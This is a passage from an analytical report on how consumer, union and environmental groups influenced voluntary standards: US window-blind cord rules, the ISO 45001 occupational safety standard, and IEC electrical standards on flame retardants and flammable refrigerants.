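| 2022 | Removed free-hanging cords from custom products, but allowed loops and retractable cords |

WCMA describes this history as steady progress, in which the worst hazards were addressed first and further changes followed as the technology allowed. The CPSC's staff had been pressing for changes since 1995, so the manufacturers were not acting entirely on their own initiative. Recalls and injury data probably explain the work on Roman shades. WCMA told the CPSC that injury reports rose in 2009 and 2010 and that it amended the standard in response. The industry announced a recall of Roman shades and roll-up blinds in December 2009. Each revision dealt with a particular way of getting caught in a cord, but until 2018 none removed operating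 cords from the most common products.

### The walk-out and the petition

In June 2010 the CPSC, Health Canada and the European Commission urged WCMA to eliminate the strangulation risk. WCMA set up a steering committee that included consumer advocates, who were optimistic at first but walked out on 1 September 2011.

The minutes in CPSC's *WCMA Steering Committee Meeting* (2011) list 40 participants from outside the agency. Four were consumer advocates, while the blind maker Hunter Douglas alone sent five people. The advocates complained that the draft ignored their proposals and that WCMA had not shared a research study with the committee. Linda Kaiser of Parents for Window Blind Safety said that 17 years of work had produced an unacceptable result. Consumer groups explained in Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Groups Walk Out of Failed Window Covering Standards Process* (2011)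 that they could no longer lend legitimacy to the process.

WCMA replied the same day with *Window Covering Manufacturers Association Releases Proposed Updates to Standard on Window-Covering Safety* (2011), which said that it had made great progress and that its standards were already the strictest in the world. But the minutes support some of the advocates' complaints. An earlier draft had said that a shade with a looped cord must not work until someone installed the device that held the loop taut. The new draft required only that the shade work less well without it. When CPSC staff asked why, the chair, who worked for a manufacturer of blinds, answered that no technical solution existed. The new draft also no longer required manufacturers to supply the wall anchors.

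The walkout did not stop the 2012 revision. The advocates had more success when they and other groups petitioned the CPSC to ban accessible cords wherever a cordless product was feasible, and to require covered cords elsewhere. The CPSC granted the petition in October 2014 and started work on a rule. One of the nine petitioners was a law firm, but there is little evidence linking lawsuits to any particular revision of the standard.

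Some sellers acted before the rule or the standard required them to. The online retailer SelectBlinds stopped selling blinds with pull cords as the CPSC began its rulemaking, according to InvestigateWest. RILA's *Current American National Standards Institute (ANSI) Process for Voluntary Safety Standards* (2016), a letter from a trade association for large retailers, says that some of the country's biggest blind sellers had promised to drop certain corded products by the end of 2018. Manufacturers that wanted to keep supplying those retailers would need cordless products even if the standard didn't require them.

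### Why the 2018 standard left out custom blinds

WCMA began reviewing the standard again in January 2016 and decided to treat stock and custom products differently. A stock blind is largely complete before anyone buys it, while a custom blind is made to order. Under the 2018 standard, stock blinds had to operate without cords, keep their cords out of children's reach, or have cords no longer than eight inches. Custom blinds could still have longer cords, although the standard made shorter cords and wands the default.

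According to the Consumer Federation of America, consumer groups had suggested separating the two before 2012 so that the most dangerous products could come first, but WCMA refused. When WCMA took up the idea a few years later, retailers objected, pointing out that a safety standard would now depend on when a blind was made and, indirectly, on how much the buyer could spend. In January 2017, consumer groups proposed dividing the products by size instead.

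WCMA's *Response to RILA on Current Window Coverings Voluntary Standards Process* (2017), a letter to the CPSC's chairman, says "This is a manufacturers' standard" and that WCMA members would make the final decision on how to divide the market. The finished text did need approval from two-thirds of a wider group that included retailers, consumer advocates and government bodies, but that group could vote only on the text the manufacturers chose to send it.

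The same letter shows that outsiders had influence. WCMA says that it defined stock blinds as broadly as possible because the CPSC wanted more products to be cordless, and that it planned its work around the CPSC's target of a ballot by the end of 2016. It also credits other participants with changes to the warning label. These admissions carry some weight because WCMA, a trade association, was defending its independence.

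In ISHN's *Turning point in fight to stop child deaths from window blinds*, the manufacturers' spokesman explained the 2018 change by saying that cordless technology had finally become good enough. The same article reports that experts thought the CPSC's rule was dead because the agency was about to get a Republican majority. The threat of a rule was therefore weaker by the time the standard came out, although it had been serious when WCMA chose its approach in 2016. The retailers' promises did not depend on who ran the CPSC. Most likely, the petition and the retailers pushed manufacturers towards cordless stock blinds, and better technology made it affordable to agree. Sales of stock blinds rose after the change, even though some prices doubled.

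### The rule that the court set aside

According to the Consumer Federation of America (2022), the manufacturers had said they would turn to custom cords within six months of the end of 2018, but they missed that date. WCMA reopened the standard in May 2021, two years earlier than ANSI's procedure required. Its technical committee did not meet until November, a month after the CPSC's staff released their plan for a mandatory rule. WCMA presented its revisions in January 2022, the same month the CPSC formally proposed the rule. The timing suggests that the prospect of a rule at least sped up the work.

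The new text removed free-hanging cords from custom blinds. It still allowed looped cords held taut by a device that owners can remove or leave unattached, and retractable cords that extend up to 36 inches. The CPSC's staff voted against it in the summer of 2022, as did the Consumer Federation of America, Parents for Window Blind Safety and a safety consultant. WCMA held another ballot to deal with the negative votes, but the CPSC's staff said this did not resolve their concerns. WCMA published the standard that December, although the consumer delegates had this time stayed to vote against it.

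In November 2022 the CPSC's four commissioners unanimously approved a rule that applied the limits for stock blinds to custom ones. They estimated that it would add as little as $24 to the cost of replacing all the custom blinds in a home, which households do about once every ten years. WCMA objected that many custom blinds had no workable cordless version, because some windows are out of reach, some blinds are too heavy, and some people with disabilities can't operate a blind without a cord. It also said that new products could take up to 48 months to reach the shops, while the rule allowed 180 days.

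The two sides also disagreed about the size of the problem. WCMA said that stock products accounted for 75 to 80% of the accidents where the type of blind was known. The CPSC attributed 36 of 86 such accidents from 2009 to 2021 (42%) to custom products, but it could not identify the type in another 123. WCMA could also point to a fall in reported accidents, from 48 in 2009 to nine in 2021, but the CPSC warned against reading much into yearly changes because reports for recent years are incomplete. Old blinds also stay on windows for years, so the accident figures are weak evidence of how well the 2018 standard works.

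WCMA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the rule. In September 2023 the court did so because of three mistakes by the CPSC:

- The CPSC had relied on its own database of accidents but had not published the reports behind it, so manufacturers could not check them.
- It had estimated the cost of the rule from the prices of stock blinds, even though it knew that custom blinds were more expensive.
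- It had insisted on the 180-day deadline against the advice of its own staff and the objections of at least 401 industry commenters, and relied instead on one manufacturer who said that the deadline was easy to meet.

But the consumer groups and the CPSC won on the question of safety. Pan found good evidence that the voluntary standard did not do enough about custom cords, and accepted the CPSC's "common-sense observation" that an operating cord can't strangle anyone if the blind doesn't have one. The rule failed because of how the CPSC had prepared it, and might have survived if the agency had been more careful.

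Congress helped the parents who campaigned for safer dressers. The STURDY Act listed what the tests must cover, and once the CPSC found that the ASTM standard met those requirements, it had to adopt the standard, without the cost-benefit analysis that had led to the window blind rule's defeat. Furniture makers also knew that a mandatory standard was probably coming whatever they did, so they had good reason to help write it. Window blind makers, by contrast, could vote down the consumer groups, wait for the CPSC to act and then sue.

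In the United States, stock blinds with long accessible cords now count as a "substantial product hazard", which companies must report to the CPSC, according to the agency's *Window Coverings 15j Rule FAQs*. The CPSC added them to its list of such hazards through a separate rule, *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2022), which also covers inner cords on both stock and custom blinds. The court case did not affect that rule. For the operating cords on custom blinds, American families still depend on the industry's 2022 standard, which took effect in June 2024, whereas Canada has banned hazardous cords on all blinds. The court left the CPSC free to write a new rule for custom blinds, as Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) noted, but the agency does not seem to have done so.

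## Workers: the international standard on occupational safety management

In March 2018 ISO published ISO 45001, its standard on managing health and safety at work. Employers who adopt it need processes for finding hazards, reducing risks and reviewing the results, and they can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet the requirements. But the standard sets no target for accidents or illness. Robertson (2018), in *Trade Union Guide ‘ISO 45001’*, warns that a firm with a poor safety record could still be certified. Robertson was the safety policy officer at the TUC, Britain's trade union federation.

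Unions could also negotiate international safety rules at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, where workers, employers and governments all have seats and agree on standards. Countries that ratify an ILO convention must follow it.

### Why unions wanted ISO to stay out

ISO first considered a standard on occupational safety management in the mid-1990s. Participants at an ISO workshop in Geneva in 1996 decided that ISO should stop and leave the work to the ILO, according to the ILO (2001). ISO's members also voted down a later proposal that unions had opposed, according to IndustriALL's *ISO Health And Safety Grab Voted Down*. The ILO issued its own guidelines in 2001. Governments, employers and workers each had seven experts at the meeting that settled them, according to the ILO's *Report of the Meeting of Experts on Guidelines on Occupational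 Safety* (2001). Employers themselves declare that they follow the guidelines, so certification firms earn nothing from them.

Meanwhile, standards bodies and certification firms had written their own document, OHSAS 18001, and the commercial arm of BSI, the British standards body, served as secretariat. The number of certificates for it and similar standards rose from about 3,900 in 2003 to more than 92,000 in 2011, according to Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2023), a report for the US Department of Labor. BSI proposed an ISO standard in February 2013, the fourth attempt to start one.

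The ILO's Governing Body asked ISO in 2007 to stay out of occupational safety management, and the ILO objected again in 2013. ISHN's *International Labour Organization expresses concerns with an ISO occupational health and safety* reproduces a letter in which ISO's head, Rob Steele, told national bodies that only ISO's members could decide whether ISO should enter a new field.

Unions disliked both ISO 45001 and the way it was written. Burrow (2014), who led the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), complained in *Brutish Standards* that at most four of the 83 experts in the working group came from workers' organisations. The ITUC had liaison status and therefore no vote. The TUC, in *Introducing the new ISO45001 safety standards*, objected to rules written by people who hoped to earn money from consulting and certification. ETUC (2016) feared that employers would present a certificate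 as evidence that they obeyed the law.

The International Organisation of Employers (IOE) also opposed the project. Employers and unions, who usually bargain against each other, both wanted the ILO to do the work, but the standards bodies continued the project.

### What the 2013 agreement promised

ISO and the ILO signed an agreement in August 2013. Under it, ISO standards on subjects within the ILO's mandate were to "respect and support" international labour standards, which would be the source of reference if the two conflicted. PSI, a global federation of public service unions, says the ILO was also supposed to be an effective participant in the drafting. The agreement began as a pilot, and the parties renewed it for a year in 2014. A similar arrangement for ISO's social responsibility standard had satisfied the ILO's conditions.

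But the agreement gave the ILO no vote. By early 2015 PSI thought ISO had broken the agreement, and said the ILO could either stay in a process that might produce an unacceptable text or pull out on principle. It expected a withdrawal to taint the standard, but thought ISO might finish it anyway. The consumer groups that walked out of the window blind committee had been in much the same position.

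The ILO was still sending objections in 2016. The final standard, which it worked on with ISO, met some of them but did not require employers to provide free protective equipment, which PSI calls a core ILO principle. In practice, the agreement gave the ILO a promise that it could cite in arguments but could enforce only by leaving.

### How the text changed between ballots

The first committee draft, in July 2014, was poorly received. According to Burrow, the ILO found workers "nearly invisible" in it. The draft let managers decide whether workers took part, and it qualified all but one of its references to workers' representatives with "where appropriate". Burrow also accused ISO of rewriting passages that the experts and the ILO had already agreed on. Burrow was campaigning against the standard, but many national bodies were also unhappy with the draft and sent about 2,500 comments.

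| Ballot | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First committee draft, October 2014 | 29 for, 17 against, 1 abstention | Failed to reach two-thirds |
| Second committee draft, June 2015 | More than 75% for | Passed |
| Draft international standard, May 2016 | 71% of committee members for, 28% of all votes against | Failed because more than a quarter voted against |
| Second draft international standard, July 2017 | Enough to go to a final ballot | Passed |
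| Final draft, January 2018 | 62 for, 4 against, 9 abstentions | Passed |

Both drafts failed narrowly. In 2014, the draft would have had a two-thirds majority of the votes for and against if two opponents had changed sides. In the next failed ballot, 28% of the votes were against. *Negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard* (2016), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the total as 58 votes. That means about 16 countries voted against the draft, and it would have passed with two fewer opponents.

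Before the 2016 ballot, ILO officials joined ISO's experts in Geneva to work through comments, according to ISO's *Workplace safety standard gets expert treatment* (2015). The resulting draft had a clause on consultation and participation, but PSI (2016) pointed out that it mentioned safety committees and workers' representatives only in an optional note and in non-binding guidance. The ITUC told its affiliates that ISO should not adopt the text without further amendment.

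After the draft failed, 114 experts met near Toronto in June 2016 to deal with about 3,000 comments. EUROGIP's *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard?* (2016) reports that they discussed the ILO's objections and other points their convenor thought important. They argued at length about how to define a worker and whether the text should state that legal requirements come first. A smaller meeting in Lithuania that autumn settled most of the comments on the standard's requirements.

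The next table sets the 2016 draft, as ETUC and PSI described it, beside the published standard, as Robertson summarises it.

| What the ILO or unions wanted | 2016 draft | 2018 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Separate meanings for participation and consultation | Did not properly distinguish them | Participation is involvement in decisions; consultation is seeking views before a decision |
| Recognition of safety committees | Only in a note and guidance | Managers must support setting them up and running them, but need not have one |
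| A role for workers' representatives | Optional | Required where representatives exist; no mention of unions |
| Compliance with the law as a minimum | Not a minimum objective, according to the ILO | Employers must commit to comply and check that they do |
| A right to leave dangerous work | Not recognised | Employers must make workers aware that they can leave |
| Free protective equipment | Not required | Not required |

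The published standard also requires employers to give workers the time, training and resources they need to take part, and to remove obstacles to participation. ISO gives all its management standards the same basic structure, which has no section on worker participation, so the committee had to add one. Robertson describes much of the result as positive. Since the unions had opposed the whole project, this is good evidence that the changes were real.

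It is harder to say who caused the improvements. The ILO had objected in writing on several of these points, and the committee then changed the text after losing a ballot. But national bodies sent most of the comments, and some may have wanted the same changes. American standards, for example, already emphasised worker involvement, and labour organisations had helped to write them. The timing is also unclear. In 2017 Robertson complained in *Workers need legal protection, not voluntary standards* that the second draft made few substantial changes. Either some improvements came very late or the unions gave the draft too little credit while campaigning against it.

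Much of what unions wanted was missing from the draft, and ISO's comment form probably made omissions harder to fix. The form ties each comment to a line or clause and asks for replacement wording. Eastern Research Group, one of whose authors sat on the American mirror committee, observes that missing requirements do not fit this format well.

Ibarloza Arrizabalaga, Allur Aranburu and Heras Saizarbitoria (2017) separate disputes about the standard's content, where unions and the ILO made progress, from disputes about whether it should exist, which they lost. Gasnier (2019), in *L’OIT face au développement de normes volontaires*, used archives and interviews at the ILO and ISO and found that worker participation was central to their dispute. The ILO also had to negotiate under ISO's rules, including its aim of avoiding technical barriers to trade.

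### Who spoke and voted for the unions

The ILO did much of the arguing for workers inside the committee. It objected to the treatment of safety committees, the unclear definitions and the weak commitment to obeying the law, and ETUC repeated these objections to its members. According to PSI, the ILO also defended workers' right to elect their own representatives. The ILO's delegation included some trade unionists, but it was small, and the committee ran several task groups at the same time.

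Only national standards bodies could block a draft. The 17 that voted no in 2014 included those of France, Germany, Sweden, Japan and the United States. The European Trade Union Institute called the result "a battle won by the unions", according to ISHN's *European unions say proposed OSH standard would scapegoat workers*. The ITUC had campaigned hard, and the margin was small enough that its campaign may have mattered. But the standards bodies had their own reasons for voting no, and nobody has shown how many changed their vote because of the unions.

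ETUC could not afford to lobby every country itself, so in April 2016 it asked its member unions to warn their ministries, contact their national standards bodies and consider joining the mirror committees that decide how countries vote. A seat on the US mirror committee costs from $500 to several thousand dollars a year, although the committee's administrator can waive the fee.

### Germany's KAN

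Germany has had a permanent organisation for preparing positions like these since 1994, the Commission for Occupational Health and Safety and Standardization (KAN). Employers, unions and the state have equal numbers of seats, and the accident insurers and the national standards body, DIN, are also members. The federal labour ministry funds KAN together with the accident insurers, which employers finance through compulsory contributions. The money pays for a permanent secretariat in which employers and unions each have their own office.

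KAN's staff read draft standards, commission research and look for a position that all the groups can accept. KAN does not write standards itself, but sends this position to the relevant DIN committee as a recommendation. DIN decides how Germany votes. A committee chair might dismiss one union expert, but would find it much harder to dismiss a position that employers, unions, insurers and the government share. The position may be weaker than the unions wanted, since employers have to agree to it.

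An official from the economics ministry said at KAN's thirtieth anniversary that Germany supplies 15 to 18% of the experts on international committees (KAN, 2024). That share gives any common German position a wide reach, but it does not show that KAN changed what those experts said.

The evidence on ISO 45001 is circumstantial too. Germany voted against the drafts of 2014 and 2016, as employers' and workers' organisations wished, but it did not oppose the final text or abstain. There is no published comment log that would link a particular clause to KAN. German safety bodies had feared that the standard would lead to more ISO work on workers' safety, and KAN (2024) says that it did. In April 2018 ISO's members voted to make the committee permanent, although the IOE had opposed this and many of its members had lobbied their national bodies.

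Germany can still decline to adopt an ISO standard. KAN reports that a standard on the road safety of delivery workers would conflict with German safety rules and that Germany has no plans to adopt it. This avoids the conflict in Germany but does not help delivery workers in other countries.

KAN's permanent staff may matter more in the long run, because ISO keeps reopening its standards. A union that sent a volunteer in 2016 would have to find another ten years later for the revision of ISO 45001. The revised standard went to ballot in June 2026, and DIN (2026) took comments from the German public until 12 August. The certification firm DNV expects ISO to publish the new version in the second half of 2027.

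### Whether legal rights help workers

Workers are clearly better protected at work where the law already gives them a bargaining position outside the committee. Robertson points out that EU law requires free protective equipment, free safety training during working hours, and consultation on all health and safety matters, whereas ISO 45001 requires consultation only on the management system. European workers therefore lost little when the committee refused to include these requirements in the standard. Where national law does not require free equipment, an employer could charge workers for their helmets and still be certified.

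The clauses that unions did win probably matter most where the law is weakest, because employers there would have to do something new to meet them. Their effect is uncertain. More than 370,000 workplaces had certificates by 2021, according to *The consequences of ISO 45001*, a study of Korean workplaces, but there was little research on what certification had changed. Auditors check whether an employer has a process for complying with the law, but do not check compliance themselves. Even the clause on safety committees can be read narrowly. ASSP's *Update on ISO Management Systems Standards* reports that in March 2024 the American mirror committee confirmed that the US version does not strictly require an employer to have one.

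Workers' legal rights are a much poorer guide to who influenced the text. France and Germany, where workers have strong rights, voted against both failed drafts, but so did the United States, where federal law gives workers no general right to a safety committee. British employers must consult union safety representatives, yet Britain's standards body, BSI, proposed the standard and voted for the 2014 draft against the TUC's wishes.

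A legal or official role seems to help more when it extends to the country's position on standards. In France, the government consults employers and unions through a national council on working conditions. The council's opinion, COCT (2016), accepted technical standards in general but questioned them in areas that belong to law or to negotiation between employers and unions. France voted against the 2014 and 2016 drafts of ISO 45001 and was one of four countries to oppose the final text, with India, Spain and Turkey. It then declined to make ISO 45001 a French standard, according to EUROGIP's *The ISO 45001 standard will be published on 12 March 2018* (2018).

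French employers could still buy the ISO version and seek certification. The CFDT (2019), a French union confederation that opposed the standard, published advice for representatives whose employers might introduce it without consulting them. France's refusal ended in 2023, when ISO 45001 became a European standard, which national bodies have to publish. The Belgian organisation Prevent notes that its content was unchanged.

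## Environment: flame retardants and refrigerants in electrical standards

Environmental groups have taken part in two long disputes at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical goods. In the first, they opposed a proposed clause that would have required the casings of televisions and other electronics to resist a candle flame. Manufacturers would probably have met it by adding toxic flame retardants to the plastic. In the second, they wanted to change an existing rule that limited flammable refrigerants and so favoured gases with a much greater effect on the climate.

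Each country's national committee has one vote at the IEC. A draft needs approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The 2016 draft of ISO 45001 failed under the same rule.

### The fire marshals' proposal

IEC standards already protected electronics against fires that start inside them. The outer casing is usually a cheap plastic with the lowest flammability rating, HB, which means that a flame takes more than three minutes to burn four inches along a horizontal strip. The IEC's *Safeguards against accidentally caused candle flame ignition* (2011) describes the test that the proposal would have added. A product passes in any of three ways:

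- The outer surface contains no more than 300 grams of combustible material.
- The parts that a candle could reach are made of plastic rated V-1 or better, which puts itself out.
- Those parts burn for no more than three minutes after contact with a test flame.

A manufacturer could therefore comply by using metal or changing the design, but chemicals were likely to be cheaper. *The Case Against Candle Resistant Electronics* (Blum and Balan, 2015) gives 2008 estimates for a $300 television. Treating the plastic with decaBDE, a bromine-based retardant, cost about $11, while the phosphorus-based alternatives cost $18 to $23.

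The proposal came from the National Association of State Fire Marshals, a group of American fire safety officials. The association began campaigning in 2000 and took its idea to the IEC in 2002. It showed that a burning casing could set a room alight, and it filmed tests on well-known manufacturers' products. Michael Kirschner and Arlene Blum later led the opposition. They wrote in the trade magazine Conformity in 2009 that the association had reportedly promised to put such tests in advertisements unless the companies changed their casings.

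The IEC committee for electronics safety, TC 108, published the test in 2006 as a technical specification, which has less standing than a full standard. The fire marshals had asked the IEC and the bodies that write American and Canadian standards to put the requirement into their product standards.

The association, which could claim to speak for the public, had close ties to the companies that would sell the chemicals. It shared an address and some staff with Sparber & Associates, a lobbying firm that worked for flame-retardant makers. The firm's founder, Peter Sparber, had been a vice president of the Tobacco Institute. A summary of the Chicago Tribune's investigation for the Association of Health Care Journalists says that the tobacco industry had planted a lobbyist inside the fire marshals' association and used the association to promote flame-retardant furniture. According to Conformity,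 chemical industry representatives also joined national committees around the world and helped defeat early attempts to stop the clause.

### Fires and toxic chemicals

Both sides accepted that treated plastic is harder to light. *Television burning test*, from the bromine industry association BSEF, promotes a video of burning televisions to make that point. They disagreed about how often candles set fire to televisions in people's homes.

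American figures suggested that such fires are very rare. John Hall, a statistician at the National Fire Protection Association, estimated that candles igniting appliance casings of every kind, including washing machines and stoves, killed about one person a year between 1993 and 1997. An engineer at the CPSC reviewed 75 fire reports from five years and found no incidents of the type the fire marshals described. The electronics industry's association counted five injuries reported to the regulator in 11 years, only one of them serious.

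Supporters of the clause relied on European figures. In *Life Cycle Assessment of Fire Retardants*, Margaret Simonson McNamee, a fire researcher at the Swedish institute SP, conservatively estimated that television fires in Europe caused 16 deaths and 197 injuries a year, with an upper limit of 160 deaths and 2,000 injuries. These figures cover all television fires, but Blum and Balan say that the vast majority start with an electrical fault inside the set. A candle test on the casing addresses those fires only indirectly.

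The data behind the European estimates were also weak. Blum and Balan traced them to a paper that applied the rate of television fires in Vällingby, a suburb of Stockholm, to the whole continent. The rate there was much higher than in England, Norway or the Netherlands. Blum and Balan add that European makers of brominated retardants paid for the research. According to Firehouse's summary, the Chicago Tribune reported that a series of industry-funded studies rested largely on a report of eight television fires in and around Stockholm.

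McNamee also argued for flame retardants on environmental grounds. She compared emissions over a television's whole life, from making the plastic to disposal and accidental fires. In her model, untreated sets released far more polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a group of toxic compounds in smoke, because they were assumed to be involved in more and larger fires. Comparing lifetime emissions is fair, but the result depends on the fire statistics. If untreated televisions rarely burn, most of the advantage of flame retardants disappears.

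Opponents had stronger evidence of harm from flame retardants, though not always from the chemicals that television makers would have used. The best data were on pentaBDE, which was common in American furniture foam until governments banned it. It and related chemicals disrupted thyroid hormones and brain development in animals. The most exposed 5% of American women tested had levels in their bodies equal to those that caused reproductive changes in laboratory animals. The US National Toxicology Program found evidence that decaBDE, a close chemical relative, causes cancer in animals. Several likely replacements, however, had few or no toxicity data.

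The case against the clause therefore rested partly on chemical resemblance and missing data. It was still a good case, because there were so few fires to justify the clause and it would have required very large quantities of chemicals. An electronics industry estimate was up to 1.7 billion pounds (about 770,000 tonnes) of extra retardants a year, while campaigners more often cited hundreds of millions of pounds.

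### How the opponents reached national committees

Blum, a chemist who was campaigning against flame retardants in furniture, heard about the clause in November 2007, when the main draft was nearly finished. The next month she asked a voting member of TC 108 about the clause's effects on health. The member replied that thirty countries were already voting and told her, "You can see it in April after it passes." A consultancy had told environmental groups that it was too late to influence the text.

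Blum recruited Kirschner, an electronics consultant whose firm belonged to ANSI, and Kirschner joined the American national committee. He found that the manufacturers disliked the clause but had given up opposing it. A telecommunications industry association had called it "without merit" years earlier, but companies lacked the technical evidence to defeat it and feared bad publicity if they tried.

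Over several months, Blum and other specialists wrote a 46-page paper on fire statistics, toxicity and recycling. Friends of the Earth and the Center for Environmental Health put her in touch with international networks, including ECOS. These groups found a contact on each national committee and taught local supporters how to discuss the subject. Scientists, doctors, firefighters and campaigners in 30 countries then asked their national committees to consider the effects on health and the environment.

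Norway provides the best evidence that this worked. Its IEC committee at first leaned towards accepting the clause because it was meant to reduce fires, but voted against it after hearing from several civil society groups. The committee's executive director, Tore Trondvold, told the environmental foundation Bellona (2008) that their input was "crucial" in reaching consensus against the proposal. Although Bellona was one of the campaigners, Trondvold wasn't part of the campaign and had no obvious reason to credit it with his committee's decision.

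### The votes from 2008 to 2015

After the first defeat, TC 108 decided in October 2008 to keep the technical specification for another three years, and a new edition came out in 2011. By then, the IEC's management board had restricted the specification's use to televisions unless a risk assessment found a problem with other products. But the new edition said that the next step would probably be a proposal for a full international standard.

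| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Candle clause in IEC 62368, a new standard for most home electronics | Rejected, with 18 of 34 countries against |
| 2008 | The same clause in IEC 60065 and IEC 60950, and in American and Canadian standards | Rejected |
| 2012 | A candle requirement for television casings | Rejected; 11 European countries voted against |
| 2013 | European requirements for television casings | Rejected; campaigners named the same 11 countries |
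| 2014 | A further candle proposal | Rejected |
| 2015 | Turning the technical specification into a full standard, which other standards could then cite | Ballot closed in March; by November the requirement was out of IEC 62368 and IEC 60065 and their European versions |

Most of these results come from the standards' opponents, who won. The figure of 11 countries, including Germany, France, Italy and the UK, comes from *Yet another “candle” standard for TV enclosures rejected in Europe* (2012), published by the Green Science Policy Institute, which Blum directs. The institute's *Another unneeded “candle” standard defeated* (2013) lists six defeats since 2008, and its *Electronics* adds the 2014 defeat. ECOS's *Success! Harmful flame retardants a no-go* (2015) credits its campaign with mobilising "a large majority of countries" but gives no count.

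Environmental groups deserve much of the credit for the 2008 outcome. They assembled the evidence and took it to committees that had not considered the chemicals' effects. But they wanted the same result as the electronics makers, who would have had to pay for the change and had more experts on the committees. The campaign gave those companies a respectable reason to vote the way they already wanted to. European law was also becoming stricter. On 1 April 2008, the European Court of Justice ended the exemption of decaBDE, the cheapest retardant, from EU restrictions on hazardous substances in electronics. Bellona reported the first vote that same month.

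Defeating the clause did not remove flame retardants from televisions. BizNGO, a group that promotes safer chemicals, published tests of 12 television casings, 11 of which contained them, at up to a third of the plastic's weight. Manufacturers could still add them voluntarily or to meet the rules on internal fires. The EU went further with a law that has banned organohalogen retardants, the class that includes decaBDE, from the casings and stands of electronic displays since March 2021. The campaign only prevented a new requirement, but a mandatory candle test would probably have made the later ban harder to pass.

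### The 150-gram limit on flammable refrigerants

Refrigerators and air conditioners move heat by circulating a gas. For years most commercial refrigerators used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are hard to ignite but trap a lot of heat if they escape. Over a century, a kilogram of R-404A, long common in supermarkets, warms the climate about as much as 3,900 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A kilogram of propane warms it about as much as three kilograms of carbon dioxide or less. Propane also cools efficiently, but it burns easily.

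The standard for commercial refrigerators, IEC 60335-2-89, used to allow no more than 150 grams of flammable refrigerant in each cooling circuit. The reasoning starts from the lowest concentration at which the gas will burn in air. For propane, this lower flammability limit is about 38 grams per cubic metre:

4 m³ × 38 g/m³ = 152 g

If all the propane escaped and mixed evenly, it could make at most about four cubic metres of air flammable. In a small kitchen of 20 cubic metres, the average concentration would be 7.5 grams per cubic metre, a fifth of the minimum that would burn. The real margin is narrower, because propane is heavier than air and can collect near the floor before it spreads.

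A household refrigerator or a small drinks cooler works well with 150 grams of refrigerant or less. A long supermarket cabinet usually needs more, so its manufacturer had to install several circuits, each with its own compressor, or use a different gas. The limit was the same regardless of the size of the shop or any design that made a leak less dangerous.

The 2019 revision raised the multiplier from 4 to 13 cubic metres, which allows 494 grams of propane, usually rounded to 500. Manufacturers who use the larger amount must meet extra conditions, including a simulated leak test to check that gas does not build up dangerously around the cabinet. The revision also allowed up to 1.2 kilograms of less flammable refrigerants. Many of these are fluorinated gases, so the chemical companies that supplied HFCs also stood to benefit.

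### Air conditioners and heat pumps

Air conditioners and heat pumps come under another standard, IEC 60335-2-40, which already linked the permitted amount to the room. For an ordinary indoor unit, the older formula was:

maximum charge in kilograms = 2.5 × LFL^(5/4) × h × √A

LFL is the lower flammability limit in kilograms per cubic metre, h is a height in metres that depends on where the unit is fixed, and A is the floor area in square metres. The height matters because gas leaking from high on a wall mixes with more air as it falls. For a wall unit, h is 1.8, so a unit in a room of 20 square metres could contain about 340 grams of propane, which is barely enough for many air conditioners. Under this formula, a wall unit with 988 grams would have needed a room of about 170 square metres.

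The 2022 edition allows up to 988 grams of propane in a standard split air conditioner, which has one unit indoors and another outside. This limit is 26 cubic metres multiplied by propane's lower flammability limit. To use the higher amounts, a manufacturer has to add safety measures, such as tighter joints or a fan that disperses leaking gas. The amount allowed still depends on the size of the room and the equipment's design.

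### Environmental groups and companies with something to sell

In 1992 Greenpeace made an important contribution from outside the committees by working with a struggling manufacturer in eastern Germany to produce a household refrigerator that used hydrocarbons. Larger companies were turning to HFCs at the time. Millions of similar refrigerators followed, so later committees could draw on years of experience with small amounts of flammable gas in people's kitchens.

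Raising the limits required a different kind of evidence, including leak rates, measurements of how gas spreads and designs that could pass the new tests. Manufacturers had the laboratories and the service records. ECOS took part in LIFE FRONT, an EU-funded project on flammable refrigerants, alongside the freezer maker AHT and the heat pump makers NIBE and ait-deutschland. All three could expect to sell more equipment if the limits rose. ECOS contributed knowledge of standards procedure and a climate argument that did not depend on anyone's sales, but it could not have supplied the engineering on its own.

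Governments also gave companies a reason to want higher limits. A 2014 EU regulation banned HFCs with a high warming effect in new self-contained commercial refrigerators from 2022, so manufacturers needed a substitute that worked in large cabinets. This makes it hard to say how much later the limits would have risen without environmental groups. Their influence on the candle clause is much clearer, because Norway's committee changed its position after hearing from them.

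### Why blocking is easier than adding

Opponents of the candle clause got 18 votes against it in 2008. If all 34 countries voted, nine would have been enough to stop it. The opponents only had to persuade each committee that the case for a change was unproven, and they could use fire statistics and toxicity studies that others had already produced. The main campaign took about half a year.

Supporters of a higher propane limit needed votes from two-thirds of the countries and had to agree on a new limit, a test and conditions that manufacturers could meet. This took years, and at each stage just over a quarter of the votes could have kept the limit at 150 grams. The same voting rule helped environmental groups defeat the candle clause, but it also made it harder to loosen a restriction they considered out of date.

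Long projects are especially hard for an organisation that depends on grants. ECOS's *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision of Regulation (EU)* reports 16 full-time staff working on standards and a 2024 standards budget of about €2.1 million, roughly 70% of it from its EU grant. ECOS has to apply for money in advance, based on the Commission's timetable for a standard. If a committee runs late, ECOS may be unable to pay its experts for the last negotiations, while a company with a product waiting for approval has a strong reason to keep paying its own. Other members could then use the absence of ECOS's experts to undo what the committee had agreed.

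ECOS also wants more formal power. In *European standards*, a position paper for ECOS, Aissani and Ruiz (2025) complain that groups like theirs carry no weight in decisions. ECOS suggests considering veto rights or binding opinions for the Annex III organisations in its consultation response. With a veto, it could have stopped the candle clause in Europe without first finding sympathetic committee members in dozens of countries. A veto would not have helped it raise the propane limit, which required test results and the votes of countries whose committees listened mainly to manufacturers.

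## Social responsibility: a committee designed to balance interests

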